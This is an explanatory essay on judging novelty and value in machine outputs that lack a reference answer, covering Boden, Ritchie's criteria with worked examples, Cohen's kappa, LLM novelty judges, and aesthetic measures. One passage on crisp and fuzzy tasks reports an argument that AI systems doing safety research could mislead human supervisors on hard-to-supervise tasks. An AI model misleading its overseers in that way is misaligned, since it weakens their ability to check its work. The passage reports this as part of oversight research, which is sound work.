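# Judging the value of new machine outputs when there is no reference answer

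## Value, novelty and the missing reference answer

Computational creativity is the branch of computer science that studies programs that write poems, compose music, propose theorems or do other work that people would call creative if a person had done it. Its researchers have long struggled to judge how good the results are. An engineer who builds a program to label photographs can compare its labels with ones that people have already checked. A known correct or accepted output is called a reference answer. A new poem has no reference answer, and neither does a new research plan, so a problem that once troubled a small academic field now also affects anyone who hands open-ended research to an AI system. Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2018), in *Evaluating Computational Creativity*, surveyed what psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists had proposed and found no consensus on a method.

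Suppose an AI system proposes training a language model on transcripts of chess players explaining their mistakes, to find out whether the model then admits its own mistakes more readily in other subjects. One expert gives the proposal 8 out of 10 because nobody has tried it and it would be cheap. Another gives it 3 because he expects any effect to be limited to chess. An answer key could not settle their disagreement, because it would have to list the correct proposals in advance. Any proposal that matched the list would therefore not be new, and a proposal that was missing from it might be better than everything on it.

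One difficulty for the examiner is that many different answers are good. Thousands of experiments on how language models handle their own errors are worth running, and no list could include them all, just as no list could include every good limerick. Judges may still agree on the value of a particular experiment or limerick when they see it.

Also, nobody knows the answer yet. The experiment would show whether chess transcripts change a model's behaviour elsewhere, but the experts have to decide before anyone runs it. A mathematician looking at an unproved conjecture is in the same position. More work, or simply time, can provide the missing answer.

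Finally, people may disagree about what counts as good. The enthusiastic expert may care most about ideas that nobody has tried, and the sceptical one about results that will hold up. They could then agree on every number in a successful experiment and still disagree about whether it deserved the money.

The chess proposal has all of these difficulties at once, but they can also occur separately. A limerick for a friend's birthday is hard to judge mainly because many different versions would be good. A conjecture in number theory is true or false, and mathematicians agree on what would count as a proof, but nobody has found one. The difficulties also need different remedies, since waiting for results helps when nobody knows the answer but doesn't help when two people want different things.

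### Novelty, surprise and typicality

Novelty is how far an output differs from what existed before, either for its maker or for everyone. The philosopher Margaret Boden supplied the usual terms in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is surprising, valuable and new to the person who has it. It is also H-creative (H for historical) if, so far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before. Her example is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare wrote it first, but the girl did the imaginative work herself. Whatever is new to history is also new to its maker, so H-creativity is a special case of P-creativity.

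The example works because the girl did not know the play. It is much harder to establish that a language model did not, since its training text may well include the play and many essays about it. For anyone who means to use the output, what often matters is whether it is new to history. A drug company, for example, gains little from a molecule that is new only to the program that proposed it.

Boden adds surprise as a separate requirement and distinguishes several kinds. An idea may be merely improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby. It may fit a familiar style of thinking in a way nobody had noticed. Or it may seem impossible until someone has it, because the existing style of thinking did not allow it. She links these to different ways of producing ideas: combining familiar ones, exploring a "conceptual space" (a structured style of thought, such as tonal harmony or an area of chemistry),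 and changing the rules of that space. Schoenberg changed the rules when he stopped requiring a composition to end in the key in which it started.

Typicality is how clearly an output belongs to the kind of thing it is meant to be. A string of random letters is new, but it isn't a poem, so the computer scientist Graeme Ritchie wanted programs to achieve typicality before anyone credited them with novelty. A study by Llano and others, which Lamb and colleagues describe, gives his worry some support. People rated random statements as more surprising than statements by either humans or a program, but rated them poorly on everything else, so a machine that maximised surprise alone would have learned to produce random statements.

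### Why "novel and valuable" became the standard

A person who replies "7,363,474" when asked for the sum of 12 and 12 has given an original answer. The psychologist Sarnoff Mednick used this example in 1962, and *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* repeats it to show why almost nobody defines creativity as novelty alone. Immanuel Kant had already remarked in 1790 that there can be "original nonsense", and on a common reading he required works of genius to be exemplary as well as original, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) recounts.

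Psychologists usually trace their own version of the definition to Morris Stein, who wrote in 1953 that a creative work is a novel one that is "accepted as tenable or useful or satisfying". Two years later Frank Barron gave a practical reason for wanting a second condition. A researcher who only counts rare responses will mistake those that come from ignorance, randomness or delusion for original ones. In 2012 Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called the pairing of originality and effectiveness "the standard definition". Abraham (2023), in *Why the Standard Definition of Creativity Fails to Capture the Creative Act*, points out that it became standard through decades of tacit use, which is weaker support than having survived a test. The second term is also still not quite settled. Writers use "useful", "fitting", "appropriate" and "valuable" interchangeably, though a poem can be valuable without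 being useful.

In evaluation, value is best defined as how good an output is for a stated audience or purpose. The reasons for requiring the audience or purpose to be stated come from people who would rather remove value altogether.

### The case against value

The psychologist Robert Weisberg argues that value should not be part of the definition of creativity, because a work's reputation can change while the work stays the same. Vincent van Gogh died poor and unknown in 1890, while Jean-Louis-Ernest Meissonier won prizes at the Paris Salon year after year. Today van Gogh is the more admired painter. Lamb and colleagues add Gregor Mendel, whose work was also ignored in his lifetime, and ask whether such people became creative after they died. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi accepts that they did, because he thinks creativity depends on the interaction between a maker and the surrounding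 culture, which keeps changing.

Weisberg's worry is partly about research in his own field, psychology. A psychologist studying the minds of great painters in 1885 would have recruited Meissonier and passed over van Gogh. Later psychologists would then have to discard the findings or show that they also applied to van Gogh. Weisberg proposes to define creativity as intentional novelty, which does not change after the work is made.

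Judgements of value vary between audiences as well as over time. Boden includes value in her definition but concedes that "valuable" has too many meanings to count, even in science. Philosophers have long tried and failed to define what makes a theory simple or elegant, and whether a finding is interesting depends on what other theories are current. Audiences can also be unfair. Lamb and colleagues cite the long neglect of art by women, which reflects the critics' bias more than the quality of the art.

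Philosophers' stock example of a harmful invention is a new and ingenious method of torture, which seems creative but is not good. David Novitz denied that such things are creative. Most others have found that hard to believe and have instead adjusted the sense in which creative things must be valuable. Paisley Livingston requires only that the product be an effective means to its intended end, whatever that end is. Berys Gaut distinguishes being good from being good of its kind, so a device can be good as an instrument of torture without being good. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird reply with the example of an elaborate torture machine that kills its victims too quickly to make them suffer. They think it may be creative even though it fails at its purpose.

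Weisberg's definition also has an awkward consequence, which he acknowledges. Anyone can deliberately write a sentence about thirty-three blind, purple-spotted giant hedgehogs living in the Tower of London, and because the sentence is new and intentional, it counts as creative. *Criterial Problems in Creative Cognition Research* treats this as a reason to keep value in the definition in some form. A little evidence about how people use the word "creative" supports Weisberg, though. In a 2015 study by Diedrich and others, judges' ratings of the creativity of ideas tracked novelty and not usefulness. But the task was to produce many unusual ideas, where usefulness mattered little, so the result may not generalize far.

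In *Generative and Adaptive Creativity*, the musician and researcher Oliver Bown (2012) separates two ways in which new things come about. In generative creativity, a system produces new patterns regardless of any benefit to itself. A spirograph does this trivially and, in Bown's view, natural evolution does it on a grand scale. In adaptive creativity, the new pattern benefits the system that made it, as when an animal solves a problem. Bown therefore drops value as a condition for creation in general, and he is often presented as Weisberg's ally, including by Lamb and colleagues. But he also writes that people expect more from an artificial creative system, because its outputs need some value established from outside.

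Lamb and colleagues give a similar reply. They argue that people judge human art and science by its value, so programs working in those fields should meet the same standard. They allow an exception for programs that only brainstorm, where novelty alone may be enough.

The reply seems right for evaluation, even if Weisberg is right about psychology. He wants a classification of people and works that will still hold in fifty years. Someone with a thousand machine-written proposals and money for ten needs to judge which are worth funding, and would still need to if everyone agreed to remove value from the definition of creativity. The objections do rule out treating value as independent of who is judging and when. Van Gogh's paintings had little value to Parisian buyers in 1889 and have enormous value to museums now, and the two statements are compatible. Evaluators can likewise rate a harmful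 invention as highly effective and separately judge that it must not be used. Lamb and colleagues accordingly advise researchers to name the specific audience for whom the products should be valuable.

### Person, process, product and audience

A judge can look for creativity beyond the finished work. In 1961 the education researcher Mel Rhodes collected 40 definitions of creativity and 16 of imagination, and sorted their contents under four headings: person, process, product and press. By "press" he meant the environment that presses on the maker. Later writers also include the work's audience. *Four PPPPerspectives on computational creativity in theory and in practice* (Jordanous, 2016) applies the scheme to computing and replaces "person" with "producer" so that it can cover a program.

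For the chess proposal, the product is the text that the two experts read. The process is how the system arrived at it, including what it considered and rejected. The producer is the system itself, with any record it has from earlier proposals, and the audience is the researchers who may or may not take the idea up. Each can provide evidence of value that the others don't. For example, a dull proposal from a system with an excellent record may deserve a second reading. The evidence can also conflict, since a careful process sometimes produces a proposal of no value.

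Jordanous checked the 41 papers at the field's main conference in 2015 and found that each of the four headings appeared in half to two thirds of them. She also cites experiments in which people who saw only a product made assumptions about the process that produced it. A score meant for the work alone may therefore partly reflect the judge's guess about how a person or machine made it.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

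People who supervise AI systems draw related distinctions. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, follows the AI researcher Jan Leike in placing research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do over what a research paper implies.

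A crisp task can lack a reference answer. Nobody has the proof of an open conjecture in advance, but people or software can check a proposed proof line by line. The lack of a workable test therefore makes evaluation hard, more than the lack of a reference answer does. Boden made a similar distinction among programs that evolve designs by random change and selection. A program that searched for leaks in oil pipelines could apply the criteria for success by itself, but programs that evolved coloured images needed a person to pick the best at each round, because nobody could state what made an image pleasing clearly enough for a computer to use.

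Fuzziness is not always a practical problem. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they could not write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues reserve the term "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding how much can be learned from a set of safety tests about a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try out. They argue that AI systems doing safety research could mislead people unintentionally, because so much of that research consists of such tasks. Systematic flaws are harder to correct than random errors, because adding more judges cancels out much of the random error but does not remove an error they all share.

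Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge well unaided, for example by breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. These methods aim to give a better training signal than human approval alone, which does not show that the work is correct on these tasks.

### Measuring agreement

Since the crisp and fuzzy labels depend partly on whether experts agree, it helps to be able to measure agreement. Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, independent judges give the same verdict. Suppose two reviewers each read the same 100 proposals and mark every one "fund" or "reject", with these results:

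| | Second reviewer funds | Second reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer funds | 8 | 12 |
| First reviewer rejects | 12 | 68 |

The two reviewers gave the same verdict on 8 + 68 = 76 of the 100 proposals, so their raw agreement is 76%. But each funded only 20 proposals, so they would often agree by chance. If each had picked 20 at random, on average they would both have funded 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the proposals and both have rejected 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, for a chance agreement of 68%.

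Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It divides the agreement that the reviewers achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less. The reviewers' agreement is much closer to chance than the raw 76% suggests. In the table, both reviewers wanted to fund only 8 of the 32 proposals that at least one of them wanted to fund. If each reviewer had funded half the proposals, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 76% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.52. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare when the judges in one were much stricter than in the other.

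Two experts who score proposals out of ten can rank them identically without giving any proposal the same score. If one gives three proposals 8, 6 and 5 and the other gives them 6, 4 and 3, their scores correlate perfectly. The appropriate statistic depends on whether the scores will be used to rank proposals or to decide which ones pass a fixed mark. Weighted versions of kappa give partial credit when scores are close but not identical.

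None of these figures measures whether the judges are right. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, despite a lack of evidence. A survey of physicists in 1880 would have found strong agreement about the aether, but that agreement would not have been evidence that it existed.

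## Comparing outputs with known examples

Anyone can compare a program's limericks with a collection of existing ones, even though nobody can list the good limericks in advance. Graeme Ritchie turned this kind of comparison into formulas. His *Assessing Creativity* (2001) proposed 14 criteria for judging whether a program had behaved creatively. *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program* (2007) corrected two of them, added four more and reviewed what had happened when other researchers used them.

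### Ritchie's framework

Suppose a programmer reads fifty published limericks and then writes a program that composes new ones. Ritchie starts from the program's basic items, which are everything it could conceivably output. Here they are all possible strings of words and punctuation, hardly any of which are limericks. Judges give each item the program produces two ratings from 0 to 1, one for typicality (typ), or how clearly the item is a limerick, and one for quality (val), or how good it is. The inspiring set (I) contains the examples that guided the programmer, here the fifty published limericks. The result set (R) contains whatever the program produced in the runs being examined.

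The ratings correspond to questions people can answer. When researchers tested JAPE, a program that made up punning riddles, they asked judges whether each item was a joke and how funny it was. Ritchie had this sort of work in mind, where people can disagree about what belongs to the genre. A program that outputs only well-formed mathematical conjectures would always get full marks for typicality, so some of his criteria would be no use in judging it.

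Ritchie wanted to know whether an output was new to the program. A judge asked to rate originality would compare the output with everything she had ever read, so he instead derived novelty from two simpler facts. An output may be untypical, which means that it departs from the norms of its genre. It may also lie outside the inspiring set, which means that the program did more than repeat its examples. A conventional limerick can be new in the second sense without being unusual.

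Ritchie also left out the program's inner workings. People usually judge a painter without knowing what went on in her head, and he wanted to treat programs the same way. He also worried about circularity. If a researcher believes that creativity requires reasoning by analogy and awards points for it, her analogical programs will score well whatever they write, and she can no longer find out whether analogy helps. Boden disagreed and thought the process mattered. The University of Edinburgh's course notes, *Creativity feedback* (2011), add that Ritchie arguably broke his own rule by using the inspiring set. He could answer that the inspiring set describes what went into a program, not what the program does when it runs.

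### Seven of the criteria

Most of the criteria need cut-off points. An output is typical if its typicality is at least α, untypical if its typicality is at most β, and good if its quality is at least γ. Call the sets of typical, untypical and good outputs T, U and V, and write n(X) for the number of outputs in a set X. The pass mark for each criterion is θ. In this notation, which is a little lighter than Ritchie's, seven of the 18 criteria are:

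| Criterion | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | average typ over R > θ | The outputs are typical on average |
| 3 | average val over R > θ | The outputs are good on average |
| 5 | n(V ∩ T) / n(T) > θ | Many of the typical outputs are good |
| 7 | n(V ∩ U) / n(U) > θ | Many of the untypical outputs are good |
| 10a | 1 − n(I ∩ R) / n(R) > θ | Few of the outputs repeat the inspiring set |
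| 16 | n(V − I) / n(R − I) > θ | Many of the outputs outside the inspiring set are good |
| 18 | n((V ∩ U) − I) / n(R − I) > θ | Many of the outputs outside the inspiring set are both good and untypical |

Criterion 1 only checks that the program does its basic job. Criterion 18 is much more demanding because it requires good work that departs from both the program's examples and the norms of the genre. A program that does well on one may do badly on the other.

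Now suppose the limerick program produces ten limericks and a panel gives them these average ratings, which are invented:

| Limerick | Typicality | Quality | In the inspiring set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 | yes |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.71 | no |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.72 | no |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | no |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.71 | no |
| 7 | 0.70 | 0.30 | no |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.85 | no |
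| 9 | 0.30 | 0.72 | no |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.24 | no |

Let α be 0.7 and β be 0.4, so that limericks 1 to 7 are typical and 8 to 10 are untypical. The results for two slightly different definitions of "good" are:

| Criterion | Good means at least 0.70 | Good means at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 5/7 = 0.71 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| 7 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| 10a | 0.80 | 0.80 |
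| 16 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 1/8 = 0.13 |
| 18 | 2/8 = 0.25 | 1/8 = 0.13 |

With a pass mark of 0.5, the program passes six of the seven criteria in the first column and only three in the second. On criterion 16, most of its new limericks count as good in the first column, but only one of eight does in the second. The judges' ratings are the same in both columns, and the results differ because limericks 3, 4, 6 and 9 have quality ratings between the two cut-offs.

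### Thresholds, ratings and inspiring sets in practice

Real ratings can produce equally large swings. Pablo Gervás applied the criteria to WASP, a program that wrote four-line stanzas modelled on a sixteenth-century Spanish sonnet, and volunteers rated 168 of them. The share of stanzas that counted as good was 24% with a quality threshold of 0.7, 50% with 0.5 and 68% with 0.3. The results for good untypical stanzas were more erratic. They made up 12% of the untypical stanzas when all the thresholds were 0.7, and 45% when Gervás lowered only the quality threshold to 0.3, but there were none when he set all the thresholds to 0.5.

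Pereira and colleagues reviewed these results in 2005 and tested two more programs. They also found that the criteria were very sensitive to the thresholds, which they had no principled way to choose. They used 0.5 throughout. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, a researcher could easily pick thresholds to make a program look good or bad.

How quality is defined can matter even more. One program that Pereira and colleagues tested, Dupond, paraphrases sentences by swapping in related words. In one version, half the paraphrases were good if quality meant preserving the sentence's meaning, but 5% were good if it meant making the sentence easier to understand. Both are reasonable goals, so the formula is of little use until someone decides what the paraphrases are for.

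Researchers have also struggled with the inspiring set. Gervás treated the one sonnet as WASP's entire inspiring set. None of the stanzas repeated it, so each criterion limited to outputs outside the inspiring set gave the same number as the corresponding criterion for all outputs. For Divago, a program that blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird", Pereira and colleagues measured typicality as closeness to the inspiring set. Ritchie objected that he had deliberately kept typicality and closeness to the inspiring set separate, and that Pereira and colleagues had changed the meaning of his formulas while keeping the symbols.

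Programmers rarely write down everything that influenced them, as Ritchie admitted in 2001. He thought machine learning would make those influences easier to identify, because the training data could serve as the inspiring set. That works for a program trained on a few hundred melodies, but a large language model's training data may include much of the public web, and companies seldom publish it.

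Criterion 10a counts only exact repeats, so even with a complete inspiring set it would miss a limerick that copies an old one but changes the bishop to a vicar. Ritchie proposed measuring the distance between items and treating anything within a distance d of the inspiring set as a repeat. He left open the value of d and how to measure distance.

Ritchie also worked with Simon Colton and Alison Pease on a test for programs that owe their successes to careful preparation by the programmer. The test involves removing a piece of the program's knowledge and seeing which good outputs disappear. If the only ones lost were already in the inspiring set, the programmer probably supplied that knowledge to reproduce them. The test has the same weakness as criterion 10a. WASP never reproduced its sonnet exactly, so its score for this kind of tuning would have been zero however closely it imitated the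 original.

The method is also cumbersome, as Anna Jordanous found in 2012, because people must rate so many outputs. In *Stepping Back to Progress Forwards* (2014), she asked developers of musical improvisation software to compare the method with four others for evaluation. One developer, Bob Keller, ranked it first, and another, Al Biles, ranked it third. Jordanous thought developers could learn little about what to improve from a list of 18 yes-or-no answers, and she pointed out that the method gives no answers for a system without finished outputs.

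Ritchie replied that his early users had misunderstood the purpose of the list. He had meant it as a set of criteria for evaluators to choose from, and had never expected a program to do well on all of them. He did like that the users reported the numbers themselves instead of comparing each one with a pass mark. This removes θ, though α, β and γ remain.

He suggested using ratings of human work for those. Haenen and Rauchas had done this in 2006 with a program that generated 21 melodies. Sixteen of the melodies passed a quality threshold near the middle of the scale, but only eight matched the average rating that the same judges gave to melodies by human composers. The second threshold is better because readers know what it represents, even if they think it too strict. Choosing criteria from a repertoire is riskier, since a researcher could choose the flattering ones after seeing the results.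 Gervás suggested fixing the thresholds beforehand, and researchers could reduce this risk by fixing the criteria beforehand too.

### RASTER

A program can also do well on the criteria while doing something absurd. Ventura's *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* describes an imaginary program, RASTER, that makes recognizable black-and-white pictures. It colours each of 157,500 pixels black or white at random, then compares the result with a random picture from the web that it has converted to black and white. If they are nearly identical, RASTER outputs its own picture. Otherwise it starts again. The number of possible pictures has more than 47,000 digits, so RASTER would almost certainly never output one, but any picture it did output would be recognizable.

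Ventura used recognizability as the rating for both typicality and quality, and gave RASTER no inspiring set. Ritchie's rules allow both choices, which together make 15 of the 18 criteria redundant, undefined or automatically zero. The remaining three concern average quality, the proportion of good outputs and the avoidance of repetition, and RASTER gets the maximum score on all of them. Ventura argued that RASTER also meets the creative tripod, Colton's rival test of skill, imagination and appreciation. He then described a faster version, iRASTER, which starts from a set of example pictures and mutates them. It satisfies six of the seven criteria that apply to it.

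Ventura concluded that RASTER is definitely not creative, but he was less sure about iRASTER. He suggested counting how many criteria a program satisfies and adding a nineteenth criterion for efficiency, such as the share of its generated pictures that a program keeps. Ritchie had anticipated parts of the problem in 2007, when he allowed for an empty inspiring set as an unusual special case and proposed random generation as a baseline for judging more serious programs.

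An efficiency criterion would rule out RASTER, but applying it would again require examining how the program works, since the finished pictures don't show how many others were discarded. The criterion also seems to miss what is wrong with the pictures, since RASTER is an extremely slow way of copying the web. It scores perfectly on avoiding repetition only because its inspiring set is empty. Ventura argued that the web pictures should not count as an inspiring set because they do not guide the search. That may be right as a reading of Ritchie, but someone who wanted new pictures would compare RASTER's output with the web anyway, and would find a near-duplicate every time. Ventura mentioned that a second threshold could reject pictures too close to existing ones, which amounts to making that comparison.

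### Checking research ideas against the literature

Someone who funds research also needs to look beyond the examples that shaped a program and compare an idea with everything published to find out whether it is new to the field. Developers have automated this comparison with LLM judges, which are large language models asked to score or compare outputs. Idea Novelty Checker searches for papers by keyword, title and passage of text, ranks them by relevance, and has a language model judge the idea against the top ten. AI Scientist, a system that automates whole research projects, includes a checker that can search an academic database for up to ten rounds before classifying an idea as new or not.

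These searches are better at disproving novelty than at proving it. A single earlier paper that contains the idea shows that it isn't new. If the search finds nothing, the idea may be new, or an earlier researcher may have described it in different words.

In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and several partners tested how well language models judge novelty. They needed ideas whose novelty was fairly clear, so they used submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. A language model picked out the passages in which reviewers praised or disputed a submission's originality, and a human annotator agreed with its reading of 47 out of 50 of them.

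The researchers classed an accepted paper as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and its ratings were in the top tenth for its area. They classed rejected papers that met the opposite conditions as less novel. This gave 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones, which should have been easy to tell apart because they came from the two extremes of the conference.

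For a second test, they replaced the less novel papers with 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that received only the name of a research area and a request for a novel idea. They assumed each of these ideas was less novel than the successful paper they paired it with. To check, they asked a computer science professor, who didn't know where the ideas came from, to compare 30 pairs. The strongest LLM judge had got most of these pairs wrong. The professor chose the human idea in all 30.

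Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI served as judges. In some trials they judged whether a single idea was novel enough for a top conference, and in others they chose the more novel of two ideas. Models sometimes favour whichever idea comes first, so each judge normally compared a pair three times in each order, and the majority answer counted.

The judges' accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the request. One prompt told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another just asked which idea was novel. On pairs that included a machine-written idea, GPT-5.4 was 52.6 percentage points less accurate with the simpler prompt, and its verdict differed between the two prompts on 55.8% of the pairs. On pairs of human papers, the same change lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by only about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 21. A developer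 who tested both judges on human papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the less sensitive to wording, then used it on machine-written ideas, where it was much more sensitive.

With the prompt about reviewers, Opus 4.6 got every pair with a machine-written idea right. But the novel idea in those pairs was always a successful conference paper, so Opus may have been recognizing successful papers rather than judging novelty. The researchers found the same pattern after rewriting all the ideas in a shared format, which makes writing style an unlikely explanation, but Opus could still have recognized a paper from its content. Also, nobody could honestly use that prompt to compare two new ideas that no reviewer has read.

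When Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judges five related abstracts for each idea, only some judges improved, by at most 16 points. The researchers examined ten cases in which the abstracts had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one. In one, a judge had correctly called a combination of two concepts novel. After seeing one paper on each concept, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another, a judge had correctly described an idea as a loose assembly of known parts, but reversed its verdict because none of the five abstracts contained the whole assembly.

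The second mistake could have come from a poor search, so the researchers also tried a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited literature searches. It scored 78 out of 100 on a measure that combines accuracy on novel and non-novel ideas, which was 11 points below Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, and it cost ten times as much. Idea Novelty Checker and the AI Scientist checker scored lower still. The cheapest simple prompt beat both by 8 to 29 points and cost as little as 1/32 as much.

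Reviewers' opinions are an imperfect standard of novelty, and only one professor checked the machine-written ideas. Neither problem affects the finding about prompts, because a judge that gives opposite verdicts on the same pair must be wrong in one of them. The main limitation is the age of the models. The researchers chose judges trained before the September 2025 submission deadline so that none could have seen the papers, and newer models may be more consistent.

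Two other papers found related problems. *Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) gave models an idea, its related work and a five-point novelty scale. The best model scored 17.2 out of 100 on a similar measure; random guessing would score about 20 if the five grades were equally common. No model correctly identified any idea in the lowest category, "not novel", and most verdicts were threes and fours. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that models and human experts contradicted each other about the novelty of research questions.

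Unreliable novelty judges also make it hard to tell whether idea generators are improving. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models, changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average. The change also moved the stronger model's share of wins by as much as 29 points, which could easily be more than the improvement a developer hopes to detect.

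### Difference and worth

Even a perfect novelty judge would leave most of the funding decision open. Readers can confirm that the chess proposal is recognizably a research proposal, and a thorough search might establish that nobody has tried it. The search might also find experiments on whether training in one subject carries over to others. Those would help the two experts who disagreed about the proposal, but as evidence about the likely result of the proposed experiment, not as a measure of how far the proposal is from earlier work.

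Ritchie's formulas have the same limit. Their measures of quality all depend on the val ratings, which judges supply. Without those ratings, an evaluator can count how many limericks are typical and how many are missing from the inspiring set, but cannot pick out the good ones. Similarly, a proposal to train a language model on bowls players' explanations of their mistakes is probably as new as the chess proposal and as clearly a research proposal, so comparison with known examples gives no reason to fund one over the other.

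## Calculating interest from the work itself

Nobody can use Ritchie's formulas until people have rated every limerick. Other researchers have tried to do without the ratings and calculate how beautiful or interesting a work is from the work itself. The mathematician George Birkhoff gave the best-known formula in his 1933 book *Aesthetic Measure*:

M = O / C

M is the aesthetic measure, O is order and C is complexity, so a design scores well if it has a lot of order for its complexity. *Special and General Computational Aesthetics* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Abraham Moles and Max Bense developed "information aesthetics" in the 1950s and 1960s, describing works in terms of information and redundancy. Researchers in computational aesthetics, which studies how to calculate beauty or predict people's judgements of it, have since tried many other quantities, such as how much a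 picture shrinks when saved as a JPEG. Lamb and colleagues report that many of these quantities correlate at least somewhat with what people like.

To use Birkhoff's formula, someone must decide what counts as order and what counts as complexity. For a polygon, one might count the axes of symmetry and divide by the number of sides. A different choice would rank different polygons highest.

### Zeros, coin flips and a repeated block

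Some of these measures have a more basic problem, which is easiest to see with three sequences of 1,000 binary digits. The first is all zeros, the second records 1,000 coin flips, and the third repeats the same irregular-looking block of ten digits a hundred times.

Suppose a compression program needs only 20 bits to describe the zeros from the start, and always needs at least 1,000 for the coin flips. The repeated block takes 1,000 bits until the program detects the repetition, and 40 afterward. For Birkhoff's formula, let complexity be the number of bits the program needs after learning, and let order be the number it has saved. We can compare this with two newer measures, Bayesian surprise, which is how far an observation shifts an observer's beliefs, and compression progress, which is how many bits the observer saves by learning.

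| Measure | All zeros | Coin flips | Repeated block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits needed before learning | 20 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bits needed after learning | 20 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Compressibility (bits saved) | 980 | 0 | 960 |
| Order over complexity | 49 | 0 | 24 |
| Wrong guesses about the next 1,000 digits | 0 | about 500 | 0 |
| Bayesian surprise | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Compression progress | 0 | 0 | 960 |

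Compressibility and order divided by complexity both rank the zeros first. Rewarding complexity or unpredictability instead would rank the coin flips first. Early theorists looked for an ideal ratio between the expected and the unexpected, which would favor something between these extremes, but they would still have had to choose the ratio.

People's ratings of surprise have a similar weakness. Llano, Hepworth and colleagues, in *Baseline Methods for Automated Fictional Ideation*, generated ideas for fiction by inverting and altering facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. This was the study in which people found random statements the most surprising but rated them poorly on every other criterion. Lamb and colleagues cite two other groups who found that ratings of novelty or surprise went down as ratings of most other desirable qualities went up. So replacing the calculation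 with a survey doesn't help if the survey asks only about surprise.

### Bayesian surprise

A stricter definition of surprise comes from Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*. They start with an observer who has several hypotheses about the world and believes each to some degree. The surprise of some data D is the difference between the observer's beliefs before and after seeing it:

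S = Σ P(M | D) × log₂ [ P(M | D) / P(M) ]

P(M) is the observer's belief in hypothesis M before seeing the data D, P(M | D) is the belief afterwards, and the sum covers all the hypotheses. Itti and Baldi call the unit a "wow", which corresponds to a doubling of belief in a hypothesis.

An event can be very unlikely without being surprising in this sense. If it is equally unlikely under two hypotheses, seeing it doesn't change the observer's beliefs about which one is true.

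Suppose the observer thinks it equally likely that a sequence is all zeros, coin flips or one particular block repeated. After 1,000 digits she is practically certain which it is. Her belief in the right hypothesis rises from a third to nearly one, so the surprise is about log₂ 3, or 1.58 wows, in all three cases. More digits of the same kind would add almost no surprise. Itti and Baldi point out that a shower of randomly coloured pixels also soon stops being surprising, although it keeps triggering simple detectors of colour and motion.

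So noise can't go on scoring forever, but it still scores as much as the pattern. The scores also depend on how the observer divides up the hypotheses. If she had listed each of the 1,024 possible ten-digit blocks as a separate hypothesis and shared a third of her belief among them, the repeated block would have scored 11.6 wows, and the coin flips would still have scored 1.58.

Itti and Baldi tested their measure on eight people watching video clips. Of 10,192 eye movements, 72% went to places that were more surprising than average, and this rose to 84% when all four people watching a clip looked at the same place. Surprise predicted where people looked nearly 20% better than the next best of six measures. This is good evidence that surprise predicts attention, but people also look at things they don't value, such as car crashes.

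### Compression progress

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted a measure that would give both the zeros and the coin flips nothing. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, calls data beautiful to an observer who can describe it in few bits, and interesting while the observer is still finding shorter descriptions. Interest is therefore the rate at which beauty increases. For a program that learns in steps, the reward after each step can be

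reward = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

where C is the number of bits a compressor needs to reproduce everything observed so far. Both compressors must work on the same history. Otherwise a program could earn rewards just by moving on to easier data.

The zeros score nothing because the program could already describe them briefly, and the coin flips score nothing because learning can't shorten their description. The repeated block scores 960 bits when the program learns the repetition, then nothing after that. Schmidhuber's own examples are an agent that sits in a dark room and one that watches a screen of white noise, both of which should get bored.

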